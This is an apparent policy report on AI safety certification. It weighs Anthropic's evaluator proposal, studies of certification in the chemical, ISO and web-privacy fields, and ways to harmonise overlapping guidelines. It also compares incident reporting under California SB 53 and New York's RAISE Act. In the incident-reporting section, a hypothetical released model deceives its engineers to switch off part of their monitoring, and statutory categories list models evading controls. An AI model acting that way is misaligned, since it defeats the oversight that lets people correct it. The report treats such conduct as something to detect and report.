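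The draft would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could displace at least part of the Illinois law. Both this bar and the federal audits would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Since the first audit would be due after a year, each developer might undergo only about five audits before then.

Anthropic's proposed framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the most capable models and question the developer. The evaluator would then publish its own review, stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions and whether the redactions were justified. It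 could generally publish anything that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

Anthropic lists several possible powers for a government agency. Under one option, the agency could act if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluator had lacked the time, access or independence to do its job properly. The agency could fine the developer or bar it from releasing more models until it had corrected the problem. This may be the proposal's most useful feature, because it would give a developer a reason to grant access even to an evaluator it expected to be critical.

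The framework leaves open who would choose the evaluator. As one safeguard against developers picking a lenient one, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

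## What certification has achieved in other industries

The Illinois audit law and the voluntary schemes are based on the assumption that outside checks make companies behave better. AI certification is too new to show whether they do. But other industries have certified factories, companies and websites for decades, and researchers have studied whether the certified ones behaved better and whether certification was the cause.

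### Why a plain comparison misleads

Suppose a region has 100 factories. The 50 well-run ones each have two chemical spills a year, and the 50 badly run ones each have six. Forty of the well-run factories and ten of the badly run ones join a certification scheme, but none of them changes how it operates. The certified factories average 2.8 spills a year and the others 5.2, so the scheme could advertise that its members have 46% fewer spills than non-members.

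The same problem can hide a benefit. Suppose 40 badly run factories join for protection from critics, along with ten well-run ones, and certification prevents a quarter of members' spills. Members then average 3.9 spills and non-members 2.8, so members look worse even though certification reduced their spills.

To deal with this, researchers can compare each factory with its own past, though a factory that joins after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway. They can match each certified firm with a similar uncertified one, but only on characteristics they can observe. They can also model the decision to join and adjust for it, which requires assumptions about why firms join. The cleanest method is to assign the treatment at random, as in the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits, but none of the studies below could do that.

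### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all the association's members had to adopt.

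As King and Lenox describe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves every year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the results, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

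King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the EPA, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. They compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and part of the industry.

In 1990 the programme's members polluted more than comparable firms. The association required its existing members to take part, so this difference does not show that polluters joined for protection. Firms that joined later were much like those already in the programme.

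Over the following years, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not after King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That second test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is not very sensitive. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the programme slowed members' emissions reductions, but they are more confident that it did not speed them up.

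The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but that drop is poor evidence that the programme worked. The faster improvement after 1990 came from non-members, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by turning critics' attention to the firms outside it.

Companies report their own emissions, which makes the figures less reliable. If members measured their pollution more carefully than other firms did, they would have looked dirtier than they were.

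The industry later changed the programme. In 2002 its defenders told the Duke Chronicle, Duke University's student newspaper, that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to join a security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox studied only the earlier version, so they found how little a code achieved without outside checks but did not measure how much the checks added.

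### ISO 14001 and pollution

Like Responsible Care, the environmental management standard ISO 14001 governs how a company runs its processes but sets no limit on pollution. The main difference is that outside auditors normally check certified facilities and return every year. A company may also declare its own conformity, but ISO encourages outside certification.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared 151 certified American facilities with 3,558 uncertified ones, all major sources of air pollution. It used regulators' records to measure how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in violation of clean-air rules.

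On average, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%. (The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all facilities, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.) Potoski and Prakash adjusted for which facilities chose to join and estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year.

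Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. If certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time, the estimate implies that the rate would have been about 19% without certification. This is plausible, because facilities with mixed records were the most likely to seek certification. A facility that had been out of compliance about half the time in 1995 and 1996 was nearly twice as likely to seek it as one that had always or never complied. Facilities inspected more often were also more likely to seek it.

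The adjustment assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by noting that American clean-air rules mostly dictate equipment and record-keeping, so a plant can emit a lot and still comply. They also tried other statistical models and got similar results. The margin of error is still wide, with a 95% confidence interval running from about one percentage point to 14.

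A facility that obeys the law more often does not necessarily pollute less. In a companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied emissions at more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified facilities reduced theirs more than uncertified ones. This finding is more directly comparable with the Responsible Care study, which also measured emissions.

However, Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four papers, published between 2005 and 2015, that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. They suggest, in an early version of their study, that heavy polluters may seek certification to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections. Certification might then do little to reduce their pollution, or might even accompany an increase. The published version, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (2019), covers American makers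 of transport equipment and concludes that encouraging certification might be an effective policy for large firms. The benefit of ISO 14001 seems to depend on the industry and the kind of firm, so a favourable result in one industry is weak evidence that certification would help in another.

### ISO 9001 and workplace injuries

ISO 9001 applies the same approach to quality management, or how a company makes sure its products and services meet requirements. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not.

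The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Sales, employment and average earnings also grew faster at those that survived. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

Matching cannot remove differences that researchers cannot observe, such as ambition. A manager who plans to expand may adopt ISO 9001 to win new customers, and the company might have grown without it. The results for survival and growth could therefore be partly due to the kind of firm that applies.

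The injury figures are more relevant to AI safety than the sales figures. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 became only slightly safer, but it is not a safety standard. ISO/IEC 42001 might improve safety more because it addresses the risks of AI directly.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and let them display a seal to reassure visitors. Microsoft and eBay used the seal, and in 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

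*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the seal identified trustworthy sites. The data covered about half a million popular websites and came from SiteAdvisor, where Edelman served on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's programs on an isolated virtual computer to look for spyware.

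Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. In the earlier formula for the value of a declaration, *a* is the share of trustworthy sites that had the seal, about 0.17%, and *b* is the share of untrustworthy sites that had it, about 0.38%. Because *b* was more than twice *a*, a customer who saw the seal had reason to trust the site less than before.

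One possible explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which had more ways to fail the tests. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The negative association weakened but remained statistically significant.

TRUSTe objected to an earlier version of the findings. It said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe, as an accreditation programme, would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which was close to Edelman's complaint. It also said that two of the four certified sites Edelman had named were no longer members and that a third had appeared on its list because of a database error. SiteAdvisor's tests covered more than TRUSTe's criteria, which did not restrict bundling spyware with downloads. A site could therefore follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail the tests, but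 visitors who saw the seal were unlikely to know that.

TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' statements about themselves. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and decided that none of them required a member to change anything.

The membership also seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 did. Edelman suggests that the reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could then exploit because customers were slow to notice the change. For this comparison, he assumes that sites behaved in earlier years as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

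The FTC (2015) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). That is less than $200 for each missed review, while TRUSTe charged as much as $7,999 a year for a single site. In the earlier calculation of whether an assessor benefits from honesty, *L* is the assessor's loss if someone discovers its failings. Here *L* was small, at least in direct penalties.

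BBBOnLine, the Better Business Bureau's online programme, was a stricter competitor and had better results. It required applicants for its privacy seal to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it evaluated them in more detail. In Edelman's data, only three of its 287 certified sites, or about 1%, were untrustworthy, though with so few sites this could be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, the association between certification and trustworthiness was negative. Neither result was statistically significant. The strict checks also slowed the programme, which had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed to new applicants.

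### Checks and consequences

The programmes differed both in who checked their members and in what happened to members that fell short.

| Programme | Who checked members | Consequence of falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Members themselves | No expulsions | Members improved no faster than other firms |
| TRUSTe | Mostly members themselves | Two revocations in ten years | Certified sites were less trustworthy than others |
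| BBBOnLine privacy seal | The programme, in some detail | Not part of Edelman's study | Certified sites were no less trustworthy than others, and perhaps more |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors | Weak sanctions | Better compliance in one study, mixed results for pollution |
| Nuclear industry's programme | An industry institute | A federal regulator could shut a plant | Rees judged it highly successful |

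The two programmes that relied on members' own reports have the worst results. Energy Star had a similar weakness when it approved products that did not exist. ISO 14001 is evidence that outside audits can help even when penalties are light. Potoski and Prakash call it a "weak sword" programme, meaning that its monitoring and sanctions are weak. Regulators and plant managers told them that the outside audit discouraged deliberate cheating. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test the audit's effect separately from that of the rest of the standard.

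The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations assesses plants for the industry, so the assessors are not fully independent. But King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute's programme in detail, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. His study covered one industry and had no comparison group, so it cannot establish how much of the improvement came from the programme.

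King later drew on research into many such programmes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. He writes that the effective ones tend to have pressure from government or campaigners, clear and impartial evaluation, and some way to revise their rules. The Accord mainly lacks this pressure, because no regulator is responsible for acting on its auditors' findings.

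Pressure from regulators may matter more than the design of the certificate. Every facility in the ISO 14001 studies was already subject to the Clean Air Act, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that certification would work as well if the law were weaker. In Gujarat, the regulator could close factories. But the members of Responsible Care were also subject to American environmental law, so government regulation is not enough to make a voluntary program work.

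Expulsions are hard to interpret on their own, because a good programme might expel nobody if all its members comply. TRUSTe's two revocations look bad because other evidence suggests that many more of its members deserved to lose the seal. A certification body for AI would therefore need to publish its inspection results along with its withdrawals, so that outsiders could tell whether a low number of withdrawals was due to compliant members or a lenient certifier.

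None of these studies compared announced inspections with unannounced ones. Surprise visits should make it harder for a developer to tidy up its records beforehand, but how much they would improve its behaviour is unknown.

A programme can also be too demanding. Cihon and colleagues recommend that failing an assessment should have serious consequences for the applicant, such as lost reputation or customers, but that the assessment should not be onerous. Otherwise, companies that already meet the criteria may not apply. BBBOnLine's small membership suggests this risk is real.

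### Where the comparison with AI is weak

There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical plants. Suppose there were 12 developers, six of them certified. Over several years, three of the uncertified developers had a serious incident, and none of the certified ones did. If incidents struck developers at random, there would still be about a 9% chance (6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10) that all three would be uncertified. Researchers would not normally treat that result as strong evidence that certification works, and they would still have to rule out the possibility that the more careful developers had applied for certification.

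The small number of developers has some advantages. A certification body could examine 12 developers thoroughly without a backlog like BBBOnLine's. King and Lenox also note that the nuclear programme involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, which may have made it easier for them to cooperate. But regulation limited economic competition between nuclear operators, while AI developers are racing one another.

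AI products also change quickly, which makes the effect of certification harder to measure. Potoski and Prakash could compare a factory's record in 1995 with its record in 2000 because the factory had changed little. An AI developer will have replaced its models several times in five years. If its latest model causes less harm than the one before, the reason may be certification or a better training method.

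*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), draws on fields such as cybersecurity, aviation and medical devices. It warns that constantly changing products are difficult to certify, and that a more detailed certificate may go out of date sooner. One response in cybersecurity is to assess a system as a whole, with less emphasis on individual measurements. CDEI also found that, in the sectors it examined, certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. The lack of results for AI so far is therefore unsurprising, and is weak evidence about whether certification will eventually work.

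The hardest problem is deciding what to measure. King and Lenox had ten years of compulsory emissions reports from one of the most closely measured industries in the United States, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Even with those data, their choice of measure was open to dispute, because their toxicity weights correlated at only 0.43 with a newer set the EPA was developing.

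AI has no agreed unit of harm comparable to a pound of arsenic emitted. A researcher could count incidents, but would have to decide how to weigh a leaked customer file against a break-in at another company, and either against a small increase in the risk of a catastrophe. Counting would also penalise developers that detect and log their incidents well. Careful reporting may similarly have made members of Responsible Care appear to pollute more.

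Certification might be easier to study for AI agents than for developers. If thousands of companies use certified and uncertified agents for similar work, insurers could compare their claims, adjust for the kinds of company that choose each, and build the record of losses they now lack. That record would not cover developers' unreleased models.

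## How overlapping guidelines can be reconciled

A developer that wants a certificate first has to choose among many guidelines. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by the Alan Turing Institute. The number of separate standards is smaller, because some entries are drafts or successive versions of the same standard. The total also does not measure conflict, because some standards, such as those for automated vehicles and speech recognition, have little to do with each other.

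Even standards from a single publisher can overlap. The IEEE has more than a dozen projects in its 7000 series on ethical technology, and Schiff finds that some of them compete to cover the same topics. The IEEE provides no tool for choosing between them. Each standard also cites others that a company should or must follow, and these cite still more. Schiff thinks many organisations probably do not follow these references adequately.

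### What overlap does to certification

Suppose a developer adopts five guidelines with 40 requirements each, and 25 of the 40 are the same in all five. Five separate audits would check 200 requirements, and five auditors might each ask the same engineer to show that the software blocks a test run that has no access list. If the auditors shared their evidence on the common requirements, they would need to check only 100 (25 + 5 × 15).

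Some repetition is useful because a second assessor may catch the first one's mistakes, as back-checks did in Gujarat. But assessors with separate contracts will mostly repeat the easy checks that every guideline includes, while a planned back-check can concentrate on the difficult ones.

Overlap also makes certificates hard to compare. One guideline may require a behaviour test every three months and allow a few failures, while another requires a yearly test and allows none. A customer choosing between two certified developers cannot tell which met the higher standard.

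A developer can exploit this by choosing the easiest guideline. Schiff expects organisations short of time to adopt whichever standard is simplest, is most popular or has the most legal force, which may not be the best one. If two guidelines differ as much as the careful and lax auditors in the earlier example, a customer who sees only the word "certified" can safely assume only the lax auditor's 66% chance of compliance.

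### From a shared list to a single standard

There are six main ways to reconcile guidelines. The table lists them from the weakest to the strongest.

| Method | What it starts from | What it produces | Who must agree | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inventory | Titles, subjects and dates of guidelines | A searchable list | Nobody, if the guidelines are public | It reveals possible overlaps but resolves none |
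| Common definitions | Terms that guidelines use differently | Shared wording for each guideline | The organisations that issue the guidelines | Guidelines can share a term and still impose different duties |
| Crosswalk | The full text of two or more guidelines | A table of matching requirements | Nobody, though the issuers' approval helps | Readers may take a loose match for an exact one |
| Common core with add-ons | A crosswalk and a decision about which requirements matter most | One shared set of requirements, with extra sets for particular uses | The issuers, and the assessors who will use the core | The core may contain only what everyone already does |
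| Mutual recognition | Evidence that two schemes have comparable requirements and assessors | A certificate or audit that counts under both | Both schemes, or both governments | Developers can choose the easier scheme |
| One replacing standard | All the existing guidelines and a way to settle disputes | A single text | Every issuer, or a legislature that can overrule them | It takes years, and adds one more guideline if the old ones survive |

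An inventory needs little cooperation but does need public documents, so it could not fully describe the August framework.

New York recently aligned the definitions in its frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with those in California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the first version and replaces it with a new article. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, both laws now define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a developer can use the same two figures to check its status in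 both states.

A common core lets a company adopt guidelines in layers. Schiff suggests starting with a broad framework, then adding standards for a particular sector or technique, and finally practical tools such as checklists. The Coalition for Health AI, for example, has mapped its blueprint for health care to a general framework from the US standards institute and is developing additions such as a template for describing models. In Europe, the IEEE is working on a joint specification that draws on its own certification programme, the German specification VDE SPEC 90012, and the Positive AI framework. The joint specification requires more agreement than the American example, because the organisations must settle on one method of evaluation.

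Mutual recognition leaves both guidelines in place but lets one assessment count for both. Schiff calls it "highly underutilized" and notes that it can be partial. If an audit under one scheme covered 30 of another scheme's 40 requirements, the second scheme could accept those results and require an audit of only the other ten.

The European Union's harmonised standards come closest to a single standard that replaces overlapping guidelines. *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how they are made. The European Commission consults interested groups and drafts a request, and a committee of member states votes on it. A European standards organisation then writes the standard, and the Commission evaluates it against the request. Member states and the European Parliament can object. The standard gains its legal effect only when the Commission publishes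 it in the EU's Official Journal.

This procedure gives many parties a say, and the standards for the AI Act are late. As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications". McFadden and colleagues report mixed experience with these in medical device regulation. The Commission credited them with improving patient safety, but some companies complained that the specifications went beyond the law and depended on databases and organisations that did not yet exist. Writing the rules centrally may save time on negotiation, but it does not provide the means to carry them out.

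### What a match in a crosswalk means

The most widely used crosswalks in AI start from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary and has 72 subcategories, each describing a result such as clear responsibility for a risk. Schiff lists NIST crosswalks to ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act, the OECD's AI principles, and documents from Canada, Singapore and Britain.

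Schiff does not count how many requirements match, and such a count would be easy to misread. The annex of ISO/IEC 42001 has only 38 controls, so it cannot match the 72 subcategories one to one, though the standard's main text contains further requirements. A crosswalk could pair every subcategory with something in the ISO standard even if most of the matches were loose.

NIST's guidance on mapping documents lets an analyst record whether two requirements are equal, one contains the other, they partly overlap, or they are unrelated. This relationship determines whether an assessor can reuse a result from one requirement for the other. A developer that tests its safeguards every month also satisfies a rule that requires the same test every quarter, but the reverse is not true. If the requirements only partly overlap, passing one does not establish that the developer meets the other.

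Comparing every pair of *n* guidelines takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalk tables, or 190 for 20 guidelines. Mapping each of the 20 to a common reference, such as NIST's framework, takes only 20. With a common reference, a publisher that changes its guideline updates one table instead of 19.

Matching guidelines to a shared reference takes less work than comparing them with each other, but it is less accurate. Suppose the reference requires developers to test models for serious risks before release. One guideline requires tests for hacking and another requires tests for racial bias. Both match the reference, so an assessor who relied on those matches could wrongly conclude that a hacking test satisfies the second guideline.

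### One incident and two deadlines

California and New York both require developers to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. New York allows 72 hours under rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's deadline is 12 days shorter than California's standard one, but the practical difference also depends on when each starts to run.

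California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

Suppose that on 1 March engineers find strong evidence that a released model has deceived them in order to switch off part of their monitoring, greatly increasing the risk of a catastrophe. They confirm it on 9 March. The New York report is due on 4 March. The California report is due on 16 March if "discovering" the incident means finding the first strong evidence, or on 24 March, 20 days after the New York report, if it means confirming the incident.

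The laws must also cover the same event. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

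New York's amended definition closely follows this one. The Accord's clause on hacking could cover a break-in by a model that injured nobody and involved no deception, but such a break-in would probably not be reportable in either state.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) is a short crosswalk of the two laws, but a developer's compliance staff would need a more detailed one.

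| Subject | California | New York | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and developers | Frontier models, with no express limit to California | The same computing threshold, but only for models with some connection to New York; universities are exempt | New York's coverage is narrower |
| Event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Close |
| Start of the deadline | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | New York's may start earlier |
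| Time allowed | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours | Different |
| Contents | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | The same four items | Equal |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Different |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the New York and California laws differ in coverage, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what a New York report contains. A crosswalk between the two laws will need regular updates because definitions that match now may diverge later. New York's regulators can make rules under the Act, while California's agencies can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

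The strictest common rule combines the earlier starting point with the shorter deadline. The developer would report to both states within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief, and within 24 hours if there was an imminent threat. In the example, it would send one document to both offices by 4 March. The developer could adopt this rule without a change to either state's law.

The disadvantage is that the engineers would still have five days of investigation left on 4 March. California would receive a report earlier than its law requires, but the report would be less reliable, and some reports would turn out to be false alarms. The developer could send a correction later, but that would reduce the saving.

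One requirement can be stricter than another only if the two differ in degree. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. If another state required developers to publish the same reports in full, no single practice would be the strictest on both secrecy and openness. A crosswalk could identify the conflict, but a legislature would have to resolve it.

Under mutual recognition, each state would accept a report that satisfied the other's law. Developers would then have little reason to meet New York's deadline, because a report filed under California's law on day 15 would count in both states. New York could protect its deadline through one-way recognition, in which California would accept reports that met New York's rules but New York would still require its own.

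Davis Polk explains that New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, and California has a similar provision. Neither provision lets a developer satisfy one state's requirement by reporting only to the other. The states would also have to arrange to share the reports they receive. The California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but it is unclear whether that phrase covers a New York agency.

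### Two kinds of outside assessment

The Accord and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate both involve an independent outside auditor, but the two auditors assess different things. The Accord's auditor assesses whether controls work as intended, while an ISO auditor assesses whether a management system meets the standard. A quick crosswalk might miss this difference and treat the two requirements as equal.

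One test of equivalence is whether a company could pass either assessment and fail the other. A company whose ISO certificate covers only its cloud service could pass every audit without anyone looking at its unreleased models. The Accord covers models during training, so the certificate would not be enough. Even if the certificate had a broader scope, an ISO auditor could confirm that staff review alarms and correct faults without trying to get a model past the monitoring system.

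Conversely, a specialist laboratory might spend a month attacking a developer's monitoring and conclude that it works well. That could satisfy the Accord, but the laboratory would not have checked whether the company assesses its effects on society or whether senior managers review the system, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The laboratory also might not be accredited to issue an ISO certificate.

The two requirements therefore only partly overlap. An Accord auditor could reuse the ISO auditor's interviews and records of corrected faults if they were recent and concerned the same models, but would still have to test the monitoring itself.

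A company could present its ISO auditor as its external auditor under the Accord, which does not define who qualifies. Its customers might then count one audit as two. Desai wants audit reports to state their scope, limitations and material findings. Readers could then compare what two auditors did as well as the rules they worked under.

A similar problem affects ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. Schiff suggests that companies that follow the ISO standard may eventually be presumed to meet the Act's requirements for managing AI. But European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality-management standard for the Act. The Act addresses risks that a product poses to people's health, safety and rights, while under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation decides which risks it will accept.

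### The case against harmonising early

Nobody yet knows which criteria make AI safer, so competing guidelines can serve as experiments. Schiff accepts that some diversity is useful and that complete uniformity could discourage experimentation. If every scheme adopted the same behaviour test, a flaw in the test would affect all of them.

Overlap can also help catch faults that a single test would miss. If three guidelines require different tests that each miss a particular fault 30% of the time, and the tests err independently, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. Real tests probably share some weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller. But a crosswalk that treated the three tests as duplicates, and let a developer run only one, would remove the benefit.

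One reply is that people learn little from competition between schemes unless somebody compares the results. Schiff points out that without enforcement or audits it is hard to tell which voluntary standards reduce harm. Shared definitions would make that easier. If every scheme counted a model's break-ins the same way, researchers could compare a scheme that requires monthly tests with one that requires yearly ones. The schemes would need to agree on how to report results, but could keep their different requirements.

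Another objection is that a common core may be only as strict as the weakest guideline. If five guidelines require tests every one, three, three, six and 12 months, the most frequent testing that all five require is once a year.

New York's amendments partly support the concern that aligning laws can weaken their requirements. According to National Law Review, reportable incidents in the version the governor first signed included events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not occurred. A theft of model weights that injured nobody could have qualified under that version, but it would not qualify by itself under the amended definition. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, however, so aligning the laws did not weaken every requirement.

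Supporters of a common core can reply that it only sets a minimum. Issuers could keep stricter tests as add-ons, and certificates could list the ones a developer had passed. This would work only if customers paid attention to the add-ons. Otherwise most developers would stop at the core, and stricter guidelines would lose applicants. Making the core stricter would prevent that, but in a voluntary scheme it might drive away the developers that most need checking.

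Early harmonisation could also make today's methods hard to replace. Standards bodies often take years to reach agreement, partly because they consult many groups. Schiff proposes interim versions every six or 12 months, and small groups that recommend urgent changes. Frequent revision would have the same drawback as AIUC-1's quarterly changes. It would also make a single standard harder for companies to plan around, which is one of the main reasons for having one.

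These objections apply much less to inventories, definitions and crosswalks, because developers and assessors can use these without giving up any guideline. They apply more strongly to a common core or a single standard that replaces existing guidelines, though how strongly depends on the requirement. Certification schemes could agree now on rules that change slowly, such as those for keeping an incident log, and accept one another's audits of the log. For behaviour tests, certification bodies have more to gain from trying several and publishing the results than from agreeing on one now.

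## Which bodies could do the coordinating

Somebody has to maintain inventories and crosswalks as guidelines change. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, have made the clearest proposal for a new body to do this, which they call a governance coordinating committee.

### The governance coordinating committee

Wallach and Marchant suggested in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2013) that each emerging technology have a committee to act as its "issue manager". They worked out the details in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, and adapted the idea to AI in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018).

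The committee would have its own staff, a leader whom all sides respect, and a steering group with members from government, industry, campaign groups, the sciences and the public. It would consult widely, sometimes with hundreds of organisations, without expecting them to reach a consensus. By contrast, the US National Research Council's committees, which advise on scientific controversies, bring together 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake. They meet for a year or two and write a report they all accept.

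The coordinating committee would first collect every significant guideline, law and proposal in one place and identify gaps, overlaps and contradictions. It would also warn of new problems, give the press and the public reliable information, and score governance programmes on whether they meet their own goals. When it found a gap, it would bring the relevant organisations together to negotiate how to fill it. For example, it could ask the Accord's signatories to agree on reporting model break-ins that state laws probably do not cover. The scoring resembles certification, but the committee would rate governance programmes rather than developers.

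Wallach and Marchant compare the committee to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without playing their instruments. The comparison is a little generous. Unlike musicians, who play the same piece and have agreed to follow the conductor, the organisations that issue AI guidelines have each written their own guidelines, and any of them could ignore the committee.

The committee could not order anyone to do anything. It would look for voluntary solutions first and recommend laws only if those were impossible or inadequate. Marchant and Wallach think this would give it some leverage, because it could warn an industry that the alternative to regulating itself was a more bureaucratic law. In the AI version, Wallach and Marchant add that the Federal Trade Commission, insurers, public buyers and courts could indirectly enforce a code of practice that the committee endorsed, though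 the committee would not control any of them.

Marchant and Wallach thought funding was probably the most difficult question. Congress or a private foundation could pay for a committee, or government and industry could share the cost, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry do for the Health Effects Institute. They advised against relying on industry alone. The closest precedent is the International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON), which ran a database of studies on the risks of nanomaterials and an online guide to handling them. According to their essay in Issues in Science and Technology, ICON was funded mainly by annual fees of $50,000 from industry members, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. By 2015 it was no longer active. Six AI developers paying the same fee would raise $300,000 a year, which is the least that Brundage and colleagues expected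 a single AAL-1 audit to cost.

### What became of the proposal

In 2015 Marchant and Wallach recommended AI for a pilot because it had few oversight bodies and opinions about it were not yet fixed. By 2018 they wanted a global committee with national and regional partners. They proposed starting with an international congress, which would write preliminary guidelines for using algorithms whose workings nobody can fully explain. This was an odd first task for a coordinating body because it risked adding another set of guidelines to coordinate, though the congress could also have endorsed existing ones.

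The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI) ran from 2018 to 2021. Its organisers planned a large meeting in Prague for April 2020, but they cancelled it six weeks beforehand because of the pandemic. They held smaller online events in 2021, and the main result was a proposal for another body, a Global Governance Network for AI.

No coordinating committee followed. Likely reasons include the pandemic and competition from several other international initiatives that had entered the field while the congress was being organised. Wallach and Marchant had also left the main practical questions open, including who would hire the staff and whether the committee would belong to government. They predicted that existing institutions would stay away if those institutions thought the committee would take over their ideas and authority. The timing may also have been bad, because the proposal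 was easiest to carry out when there were few guidelines to reconcile, and few organisations can have felt much need for it then.

### Five existing candidates

Several organisations already do part of the coordinating. ISO and the IEC have a joint committee on AI, and a European committee writes the standards for the EU's AI Act. The US government has its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Two others are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

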